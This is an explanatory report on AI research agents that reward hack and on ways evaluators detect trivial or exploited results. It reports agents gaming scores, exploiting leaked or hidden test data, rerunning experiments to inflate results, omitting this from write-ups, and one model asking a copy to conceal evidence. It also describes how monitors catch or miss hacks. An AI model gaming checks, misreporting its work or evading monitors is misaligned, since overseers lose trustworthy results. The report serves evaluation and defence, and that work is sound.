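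Under the rule against shortcuts, agents had to reject any gain that seemed to come from leakage, duplication or overlapping sources, and report the problem. On average, the rule lowered the hacking rate by 6.2 percentage points. Most of this came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, and four of the other agents showed no significant change. In a smaller experiment, agents also had to label each of their attempts as valid, invalid or unsure. Among runs with at least one recorded attempt, 56.3% ended in a hack, compared with 55.6% without the labels.

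The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, and a third judge from a different developer found hacking in 59.5%. Models can agree and still be wrong. Prasad and colleagues also had people label 31 runs, deliberately focusing on difficult cases, including some on which the judges had disagreed. On the 25 runs that could be compared, each judge matched the human label 19 times. This audit is too small and selective to give an error rate for the whole experiment.

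It is uncertain how far the findings apply to real research, because real datasets seldom contain a shortcut so easy to find and so rewarding. Prasad and colleagues therefore seem to claim too much in calling their result a lower bound on how often agents will pursue such strategies when they can.

Some cases are also arguably not hacks. A company that wants predictions for its existing users should average their past values, and the basic instructions don't specify that the hidden test contains only new users. The sample log in those instructions lists "try target mean by group" as an ordinary experiment, though the imaginary researcher discarded it. This objection is much weaker once the rule names overlapping sources as invalid, and the average rate with the rule was still 54%.

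### What the agents knew

Prasad and colleagues also examined what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges had called hacks. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the runs by how much awareness the text showed:

| What the agent wrote | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| Made only general remarks about overfitting or generalisation | 33.0% |
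| Showed no awareness | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 0.9% |

Agents showed awareness in 59.3% of the hacked runs, or 92.4% if general remarks count. The lower figure is more useful because remarks that a model might overfit are routine in machine learning and don't show that the agent saw this particular problem.

Even the 59.3% does not show that the agents knew they were cheating. An agent that writes "averaging each user's past values works best" understands its method but may think it is legitimate. Only the agents in the 16.6% clearly noticed a problem and submitted the solution anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its hacked runs and questioned it in 1.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%.

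The rule against shortcuts changed the agents' descriptions more than their behaviour. In 238 matched pairs of runs that ended in a hack both with and without the rule, the share that questioned the method rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it. The agents that questioned the method under the rule had read that such gains were invalid, recognised one and kept it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their hacks.

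An evaluator can't conclude that an agent didn't cheat just because its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, doesn't mention cheating. In security tests by Britain's AISI, every model tried to cheat, and the models often did not mention it in their chain of thought. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. They may have been defending themselves or have misunderstood the rules all along.

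### Flawed tasks or a tendency to seek score

If agents exploit a task because it is badly designed, fixing the task should solve the problem, and the exploit reveals little about the agents. If they exploit it because they tend to pursue scores over instructions, they will probably exploit other tasks too. There is good evidence for both explanations.

The same model can hack far more often on some tasks than on others. In June 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on a set of software tasks called HCAST. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it eventually hacked in every run. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different software.

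Before building *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues ran several agents on Karpathy's setup for improving the training of a small language model. They saw no clear cheating, even when they told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the result or set impossible targets. But four of five runs cheated on a version of PostTrainBench without its rules against specific cheats. These experiments were small, but they suggest that an agent is less likely to cheat when it has a strict procedure to follow and plenty of honest changes left to try.

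Ambiguity cannot explain everything, because clearer instructions often fail. METR added different sentences to a task that o3 frequently hacked, ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added to the task | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the designer probably intended | 95% |
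| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| A statement that Alzheimer's researchers would use the result, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, the differences could easily be chance, but the rate stayed high in every row. METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

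OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the tendency more directly in an experiment that Rogero summarises. They fine-tuned o3 with information about what its users and developer wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded, then observed what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

Training may explain this. Reinforcement learning makes any behavior that earned a high reward more likely, including a hack. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay from around the time of o3, adds that training may also teach habits that are useful but make hacking more likely on new tasks, such as persistence and trying unlikely solutions when nothing else works.

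The two explanations are compatible, and the *BAITBENCH* data fit a combination of them. When a run without the rule ended in a hack, the matching run with the rule also did 84% of the time (282 of 337 pairs). When the run without the rule was honest, the matching run ended in a hack 13% of the time (27 of 215). Each pair had the same agent and dataset, so these figures show that hacking is repeatable but not whether the agent or the task is responsible. Agents differed on the same task, which suggests that the agent matters, and all but one showed a clear drop on the coin-flip task, which suggests that the task matters too.

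A single exploit is fairly good evidence of how the same agent will behave on similar tasks, especially if it can see the scoring rule and has no easy way to improve its score honestly, but it is weak evidence of how the agent behaves in general. METR (2026) cautions in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that cheating rates depend on the prompts and the exact wording of tasks as well as on the model.

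An evaluator also can't assume that more capable agents are more likely to hack, or less likely. Rogero describes three studies that found different patterns. One by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, found more hacking among more capable models, except in the GPT family. *ImpossibleBench* also found more hacking among more capable models, but the exception was Claude models instead. *SpecBench* found less hacking among more capable models.

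Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A more capable agent can carry out more kinds of hack but needs them less often. Consistent with this, Thaman found that models that behave honestly on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

The most serious reason to care about a small exploit is that a model that learns to hack may also learn other bad behaviour. According to Rogero's summary of a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

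*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. Misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. This makes it less likely that training alone caused the rise.

Both studies tested a mitigation called inoculation prompting. During training, the developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following instructions. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way behaved about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack.

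The same paper describes an attempt to produce this effect without the prompt, by training a model on synthetic documents meant to convince it that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model adopted the belief and even defended it in debates, but the belief did not protect it. Nobody fully understands why inoculation prompting works. Rogero notes that it has gaps and that its developers recommend it only as one safeguard among several.

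These experiments give evaluators a reason to ask whether an agent knew its method was unintended. The inoculated models also learned to hack but showed little of the other misbehaviour. That misbehaviour seems to depend on whether a model regards hacking as permitted or forbidden when it learns to do it. An agent that picks the luckiest of 20 runs because it was instructed to maximise the score is therefore less worrying than one that does so after reading a rule against it.

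The experiments also concern hacks that training rewarded. An agent that exploits a leaderboard usually gets no such reward, so the exploit does not change the agent. As METR points out, the behaviour is instead a sign of what earlier training may have taught it. The exploit could do new damage if a developer uses the results of research runs to train the next agent. Training would then reinforce any undetected trivial exploit, and possibly the wider misbehaviour too.

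### What remains of the agent's other results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows most clearly how hacking can damage other findings. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

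METR's estimate of the time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is its usual practice, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. When METR discarded the affected runs, several of the longest tasks had no data left, and the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

None of the three figures is clearly right. An agent that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement and relied partly on other benchmarks and long-term trends. The exploits also made the honest results less informative, because those results no longer came from a fair sample of the tasks.

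Exploits can affect a large share of an agent's successes. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

An agent's account of its research needs to be checked as carefully as its scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training language models further. The goal was to match the gains from a recent method that human researchers had developed and neither model had seen.

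When they struggled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own.

Both write-ups described in detail methods that did little, but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. They misled by leaving things out, not by saying anything directly untrue. Omissions are harder to catch than a false number because a reviewer has to know what is missing. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

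Sol's work still had some value despite the exploit. After Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns, Sol had a small improvement left and Fable 5 had none. Sol's improvement was 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for slower training. Owen and Bye would not have found this by discarding Sol's work or accepting its write-up.

Similarly, the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment hacked repeatedly, but their best method for the chat task also worked when Wen and colleagues tested it on mathematics. Another of the agents' methods failed in a production trial, but that isn't evidence of hacking, since methods developed without hacking often fail in new settings.

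When an agent hacks one benchmark, how much to doubt its other results depends on how they were checked. The hack casts the most doubt on results from the same scoring system, on comparisons where the agent chose which runs to report, and on claims of novelty. It should matter little for a model that independent evaluators have tested on suitable new data.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Such checks work only if people can recognise a good result. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues argue that people often can't do this in alignment research. They claim that even if agents don't deliberately sabotage the work, automating it could lead developers to release a dangerous system they believe is safe.

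Bowkis and colleagues start from the premise that alignment research has to produce an overall estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be covertly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't deploy the system to see whether it causes a catastrophe. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on smaller models, and then judge how relevant the results are. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which are tasks with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

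If people train agents on flawed judgements, the agents will make mistakes that people don't notice. Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the problem to be worse with agents. Training for human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. They produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and their arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow.

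The majority-vote shortcut in the weak-to-strong experiment shows that an error can pass a reasonable check. It worked on the out-of-distribution test, so a reviewer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the method generalised.

Even correct findings can mislead when someone combines them wrongly. As an invented example, suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Copies of one agent share training and are likely to share assumptions, so agreement among ten copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent researchers.

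In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because the first clear sign of an error might come after the release of a dangerous system. METR argues that reward hacking may hold back automated safety research more than research that makes AI more powerful, because researchers can measure a program's speed or a model's training loss much more reliably than a model's alignment.

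One objection is that agents are easier to audit than people. They leave a complete record of their commands, and an evaluator can rerun their experiments with fresh data or ask a different model to look for faults. Careful review did uncover the reruns in Epoch AI's experiment and many hacks in the weak-to-strong experiment. The objection is a good one for results that somebody can retest, such as whether a training method works, but it is less convincing for judgements about what a result implies, since rerunning an experiment does not show whether it measured the right thing.

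Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and they see two possible ways forward. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't. Or they could break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people make more reliably, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Both approaches have unsolved problems. Nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over without some way of judging the harder task, and existing methods of combining small judgements do not handle shared assumptions well.

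The disagreement is partly about whether the exploits found so far are representative of all the errors. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because it thought monitoring that catches cheating would probably also catch something worse. But in some of OpenAI's own incidents, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR therefore warned that it could become more concerned if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

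## Detecting that a result rests on a trivial strategy

An evaluator who suspects a trivial strategy can run several tests on the submission itself, without relying on what the agent wrote about it. The code and the trajectory provide further evidence, though people and models often misread them.

### Score trivial predictors through the same evaluator

The cheapest test is to submit some trivial strategies and see what they earn. For the coding testbed of the weak-to-strong experiment, where the question is whether a program is correct, a series might include:

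- the same label for every program
- the best of 20 sets of random labels
- a rule that uses only the difficulty of the problem
- a rule that uses only the length of the program
- a small classifier that sees the program but not the problem it should solve
- the weak teacher's own predictions

Researchers should run trivial predictors through the same evaluator that scored the agent, because its quirks can give high scores to answers that look worthless. For example, a kernel that returned only zeros passed some tasks because the checker allowed a fixed error of 0.01.

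*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) used an empty stub as a trivial baseline. Agents started from the stub and wrote programs to detect and split passages in recordings of Quran recitation. On held-out data, all twelve runs beat the stub by factors of 3 to 25 on the full metric. However, an empty stub is easy to beat, and a program that always splits a recording at the same points would have been a harder test.

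If a trivial predictor matches the agent's score, the score is not evidence of greater ability, but the match does not prove that the agent used the predictor's strategy. A clear win over every predictor on the list rules out only those predictors. For example, the designers of the coding testbed would probably have listed difficulty, which they had already balanced, but not which model wrote each program.

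### Measure how much a partial input reveals

The accuracy of a partial-input predictor is hard to compare across datasets, because a constant answer earns 50% on one and 90% on another. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use a measure that avoids this problem. Usable information is the amount, in bits, by which an input helps a given family of models to predict the label:

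usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the lowest average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) that a model in the family can reach with an empty input, and H(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with the input X. To estimate the two terms, an evaluator fine-tunes one copy of a model on empty inputs and another on the real ones, then computes both averages on held-out items. Fine-tuning a third copy on only part of each input shows how much that part reveals about the label. If the input has nothing to do with the label, the usable information is zero, however common the majority label is.

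In the invented coding data from earlier, half of all programs were right, but model A's were right 80% of the time and model B's only 20%. Without any input, the best prediction is 0.5 for every program, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. Knowing which model wrote each program lowers the average loss to 0.72 bits, so this knowledge provides 0.28 bits of information about whether the program is right. Difficulty provides none, because half of the programs are right at every level.

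Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the measure to SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses, using BERT. The table gives the average for each label, in bits:

| What BERT sees | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

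The hypothesis alone provides about half the information BERT gets from the whole pair, and word order adds very little. In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, 50 potentially offensive words contained 0.490 of the 0.724 bits BERT could extract from the full text.

A conditional version of the measure shows how much the rest of the input adds once the model already has the shortcut. An evaluator wants this number to be large, because if it is close to zero, a model of that kind gains almost nothing on the dataset by using the rest of the input, and its score can't show that it used more than the shortcut.

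The result depends on the models in the family. Encrypting a text removes no information in the ordinary sense, but it leaves nothing usable for a model that can't decrypt it. A newer model may find clues in a partial input that BERT missed, so a low figure rules out a shortcut in the dataset only for models like the one tested. The measure also describes only the dataset, so the evaluator has to look at the submission's answers to find out whether it used the shortcut.

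### Compare errors item by item

Suppose a test has 1,000 items with two possible labels. A known shortcut gets 820 right and the agent's submission gets 825. The two scores are nearly equal, but two quite different methods could produce them. The evaluator therefore splits the items by whether the shortcut is right:

| | Right where the shortcut is right (820 items) | Right where the shortcut is wrong (180 items) | Total right |
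|---|---|---|---|
| The submission | 810 | 15 | 825 |
| An unrelated method of equal accuracy | about 677 | about 148 | 825 |

A method unrelated to the shortcut would be right on 82.5% of the items in each group. The submission is right on only 8% of the items that the shortcut misses, so it almost certainly uses the shortcut or something very similar.

The general measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) developed in *Beyond accuracy* to test whether neural networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong, so two methods agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong.

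Here the submission and the shortcut agree on 810 + 165 = 975 items, so the observed agreement is 0.975. Two independent methods with these accuracies would agree on 0.82 × 0.825 + 0.18 × 0.175 = 0.708 of the items. Kappa is (0.975 − 0.708) / (1 − 0.708), or 0.91. A kappa of 0 would mean the errors are independent, and 1 would mean they are identical.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two methods have the same accuracy, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce the overlap, answering the rest independently. In this example, the submission behaves as if it copied the shortcut on about 90% of the items. It would then copy 162 of the shortcut's 180 mistakes and get about 15 of the other 18 items right, as the table shows.

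Kappa can be low even when a submission relies on the shortcut, because a difference in accuracy between the two limits how high kappa can go. Suppose an agent uses it throughout but repairs 130 of the shortcut's 180 failures, which raises the agent's accuracy to 0.95. Kappa is then only 0.39. The raw counts are more informative here, since an unrelated method with the same accuracy would get about 171 of those 180 items right, compared with the agent's 130.

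Kappa is also noisy on small tests. Klein and colleagues recommend resampling the items with replacement many times, recalculating kappa each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, that range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items.

Two methods can have a high κ and still work differently, just as two sorting programs can use different algorithms and always return the same list. Honest methods may also share errors with a shortcut because some items are hard for every method. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors.

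The evaluator can control for shared difficulty by also measuring the shortcut's agreement (κ) with an honest method, such as the fully supervised model. If κ is 0.3 for that model and 0.91 for the submission, shared difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap.

When there are more than two possible answers, which wrong answer each method gives also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) recommends counting different wrong answers as disagreement. If the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 12, a shortcut and a submission that both give 7 are more alike than if one gives 7 and the other gives 30.

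### Remove what the objective names

To check whether a weak-to-strong method depends on its teacher, an evaluator can shuffle the teacher's labels among the training items and run the method again. The evaluator should still calculate PGR from the original teacher and ceiling scores. A method that depends on the teacher should fall to about chance, which is a PGR of about −0.40 with the invented teacher and ceiling scores from earlier.

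The shuffled labels must be no better than chance. Burns and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels to match a weak teacher's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels were, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. An evaluator who made the teacher's labels noisier instead of useless might therefore see a high PGR even from a method that depends on them completely.

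Shuffling the teacher's labels once may not be enough. One of the agents' methods for the chat testbed, with a PGR of 0.93, trains a probe whose two outputs have no fixed meaning. It decides which output means that a response is better partly from the teacher's labels. If a method needed the teacher only for that decision, shuffling the labels would make the decision random, and about half of the runs would still score highly.

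Researchers in other fields use shuffling as a formal test. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) describes retraining the classifier on many shuffled copies of the labels and counting how often it scores at least as well as it does on the real ones. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied such a test to models that classify recordings of brain activity. On one dataset, the score fell from 0.793 with the real labels to an average of 0.502 over 100 shuffles. On another, it fell from 0.670 to 0.517, but scores on shuffled labels varied so much that the difference could have been chance (p = 0.099).

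A score can survive shuffling without coming from a shortcut. In reinforcement learning, a language model can improve even when its rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward signals, describes the best-known case. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Training therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain without any information about which answers were right.

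Researchers disagree about why. The training algorithm may strengthen behaviors that the model already had, such as reasoning in code. The benchmark may also have been in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of another model on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one gained more than the other, so the gain must depend partly on what the model has already learned. Prompts made of random tokens, which contained no information about the task, produced little improvement.

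A weak-to-strong method could likewise ignore the teacher and draw on the student's own knowledge, as unsupervised elicitation openly does. To distinguish this from a shortcut, the evaluator can replace the student with an untrained network of the same design. The score of an elicitation method should then collapse, because the untrained network has no knowledge to draw on. A method that counts answers should keep its score, because it uses neither the teacher nor the student.

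A score that stays the same when the labels are randomized also doesn't prove that the code never reads them. The agents' method that reached a PGR of 0.78 estimates how often the teacher is wrong and relies on the student where the teacher seems unreliable, so it should learn to ignore random labels. If its PGR stayed at 0.78 with random labels, the real labels would have been redundant, even though the method was designed to use them.

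### Test on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

An evaluator who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it most directly with items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Beyond accuracy* used pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, so each answer showed whether a classifier had relied on outline or texture.

The invented coding data already contain such items: 20 incorrect programs by model A, which is usually right, and 20 correct programs by model B, which is usually wrong. A rule based on authorship gets all 40 wrong. A method that judges the programs themselves with 80% accuracy gets about 32 right.

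Reversing the shortcut gives a clearer result than removing it. If the 40 programs came from new authors, the authorship rule would do no better than chance and get about 20 right, which is closer to 32 than its score would be with the shortcut reversed. *BAITBENCH* removes its shortcuts from the hidden test rather than reversing them. Prasad and colleagues found that the median drop in accuracy from the public test to the hidden one was 0.25 in runs the judges called hacks and 0.005 in the others. However, the judges had seen the hidden scores, so this shows that their verdicts were consistent with the scores, not that the verdicts were right.

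Items chosen because a simple predictor fails on them may also be harder than usual or have the wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabelled items among those on which BERT did worst. Such errors make an honest method look like a shortcut, because the evaluator marks its correct answers wrong. Someone should therefore check the labels by hand, which is feasible for 40 items.

The main limitation is that the evaluator has to guess the shortcut first. A method that passes may rely on a different one.

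### Test on a dataset built by another process

Wen and colleagues recommended a final test on a new dataset, which can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Its sources, authors and selection rules need to differ from those of the training data, since the shortcuts in the weak-to-strong experiment survived out-of-distribution tests that shared them. The dataset should also be newer than the models involved. *Checking the Checkers* warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful, and the gains from random rewards largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025.

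A submission's score on the new dataset is ambiguous on its own. If the score falls, the method may have relied on a shortcut, or the new dataset may be harder. Running an established honest method on both datasets helps, because if its score falls as far, difficulty is the likelier explanation. If the submission's score holds, the shortcut may exist in the new dataset too, so the evaluator should score the trivial predictors there as well. For example, if picking the most frequent answer earns a PGR of 0.9 on the old mathematics problems and −0.4 on the new ones, a submission that earns 0.9 on both can't be relying on that strategy alone.

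### Reading code and trajectories

The tests so far examine what a submission does. The agent's trajectory may show directly how it got its score, but it can be very long. In October 2026, Li and colleagues released HackBench to measure how well models find hacks in trajectories.

HackBench contains 169 trajectories from 13 machine learning research tasks, each with at least one hack. The median trajectory has more than a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is part of a hack. In 41 trajectories, the agent hacked on its own. For the other 128, a language model, GLM-5.2, inserted hacking commands into real runs and changed the later outputs to match. Two other models audited the insertions, and people settled the cases where those two models disagreed.

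A monitor reads the whole trajectory, in which every command has a number, and returns the numbers of the hacking commands. The benchmark calculates the precision, recall and F1 of these answers for each trajectory and then averages them, here as percentages:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
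| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| Flag every command | 4.4 | 100 | at most 8.4 |

The last row is a trivial baseline, calculated from the benchmark's statistics, for a monitor that flags every command. On average, 4.4% of the commands in a trajectory are part of a hack, so this monitor has perfect recall and a mean precision of 4.4%. Its F1 on a trajectory where a share p of the commands are part of a hack is 2p / (1 + p), and its mean F1 across trajectories is at most 8.4%. All eight monitors did far better.

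Other trivial predictors would be more demanding baselines. Li and colleagues argue that string matching cannot find the hacks, and scoring a keyword search would test this in minutes. Another predictor could use only the style of each command, since GPT-5.5 produced some of the original trajectories and the commands inserted into those came from a different source. The coding testbed of the weak-to-strong experiment had a similar flaw.

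Every HackBench trajectory contains a hack, so the benchmark does not measure how often a monitor flags a clean run. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) measured this for the simpler task of judging whether there is a hack anywhere in a run. GPT-5.4 rated runs with known exploits and 2,352 legitimate runs. With a cutoff that flagged 5% of the legitimate runs, it caught 82% of the hacks. When it saw only the agent's actions and their outputs, without the agent's commentary, it caught 44%.

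Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem if hacks are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain a hack. The monitor catches 41 of them and also flags about 48 of the 950 clean runs, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct. Without the commentary, it catches 22, and about a third of its alarms are correct.

#### Hacks and honest failures

False alarms are most likely when an honest agent has failed but still has a high score. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studies these cases with a task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent's visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work.

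To label each run, Kezendirane undid the suspicious action in the final state and recalculated the score. Suppose one agent handles all six orders but gets three wrong, while another handles three correctly and deletes the rest. Both have a visible score of 1.0. Restoring the deleted orders lowers the second agent's score to 0.5, while the first agent's score stays at 1.0 because it deleted nothing. This procedure shows whether an action raised the score, but not whether the agent meant to cheat.

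Kezendirane then tested monitors on 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures:

| Monitor | Exploits flagged | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

The rules did best because they described the two known ways to cheat. They missed a third, in which the agent added easy orders to its list and completed those. Gemini also missed it in all 25 new test runs, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. With one prompt and a plain log of actions, the small Llama model flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar-looking honest runs, but every explanation gave the same false reason, that the agent had removed orders. A correct flag with a false explanation can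 still be useful if someone checks the run. These results come from a single artificial task and a small sample of exploits.

#### Evidence outside the transcript

Sometimes a transcript doesn't contain the decisive fact. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. One agent built a matching system from the supplied files. Another found the task's public source online, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both passed, and nothing in the second agent's output file showed where its answers came from.

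BenchShield records events in the surrounding infrastructure, such as which resources an agent reached and what entered the scoring program. It was 96% accurate at detecting whether a run had used an exploit, while a detector that read only the transcript was 36% accurate, which is worse than random guessing. Infrastructure records can show that an agent downloaded a file, for example, but someone still has to judge whether the task allowed it.

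### What each exploit leaves behind

Different exploits leave different evidence, so a suspicion about one of them suggests where to look:

| Exploit | In the submission | In the code or logs | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | The same label throughout | A fixed return value, or a classifier whose outputs barely vary | Count the labels |
| Unchanged starting model | Weights identical to the original | A learning rate of zero, or no training run | Compare the files |
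| Clue in part of the input | Errors that match a partial-input predictor's | Grouping by source, length or style | Compare errors, then reverse the clue |
| Most frequent answer | Errors on problems where a wrong answer is common | Code that counts answers and ignores the teacher | Shuffle the teacher's labels |
| Repeated submission | A score that falls with fresh seeds | Many nearly identical submissions | Rerun the method |
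| Copied answers | Agreement with the answer key even where the key is wrong | Downloads or reads of hidden files | Search the infrastructure records |

If a classifier learned a partial-input clue during ordinary training, the agent's script looks the same as a legitimate one, and the classifier's reliance on the clue can be detected only from its errors.

For some exploits, the best evidence is in the scoring server's log. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents found the correct label for an item by submitting their predictions twice, changing only that item's answer, and seeing which submission got the higher PGR. They did this for the five items they were least certain about. Five labels hardly affect the score, but pairs of submissions that differ in a single prediction are easy to find in the log.

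### An order of tests by cost

The cheapest checks need no training and can settle many cases, so it makes sense to do them first:

1. **Inspect the output.** Count the labels, compare the submitted model with the original, and search the submission log for near-duplicates. This takes minutes.
2. **Score the trivial predictors and compare errors.** Constants and simple rules need almost no computation. A partial-input classifier needs a short training run. The comparison also requires the submission's answer to each item, so the evaluator should save these and not just the total.
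3. **Read the code and the trajectory.** Fixed rules can look for known exploits, and a capable model can look for others. A person should check anything they flag. Questioning the agent during the run may suggest where to look, but its answers need checking too.
4. **Run the method again.** Use fresh seeds first, then shuffled labels. A training run in the weak-to-strong experiment took under two hours, so three shuffles would take up to six. A formal test needs at least 19 shuffles to reach p = 0.05, or up to 38 hours, but a fall from a PGR of 0.9 to −0.4 is obvious without one.
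5. **Build items on which the suspected shortcut fails.** This takes human time, mostly to write the items and check their labels.
6. **Build or obtain a new dataset.** This costs the most, and the evaluator can use the dataset as a clean test only until agents start to adapt to its scores.

The evaluator can stop early if a check clearly explains the result, for example by showing that a submission has only one label. If developers plan to use the method on a model they will release, the evaluator should continue to the next step even after a clean result. Counting answers, for example, would pass the first step because its labels vary and each submission can be new. It would fail the second only if somebody had put it on the list of trivial predictors, but shuffling the teacher's labels would expose it either way.

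## Designing tasks so that trivial strategies earn nothing

By the time an evaluator detects a trivial strategy, the agent has already used computing time on it. Designers can try to prevent this by building tasks in which such strategies score zero. Telling agents not to cheat and setting practical limits on submissions each have only a modest effect, so most of the protection has to come from the data and the scoring.

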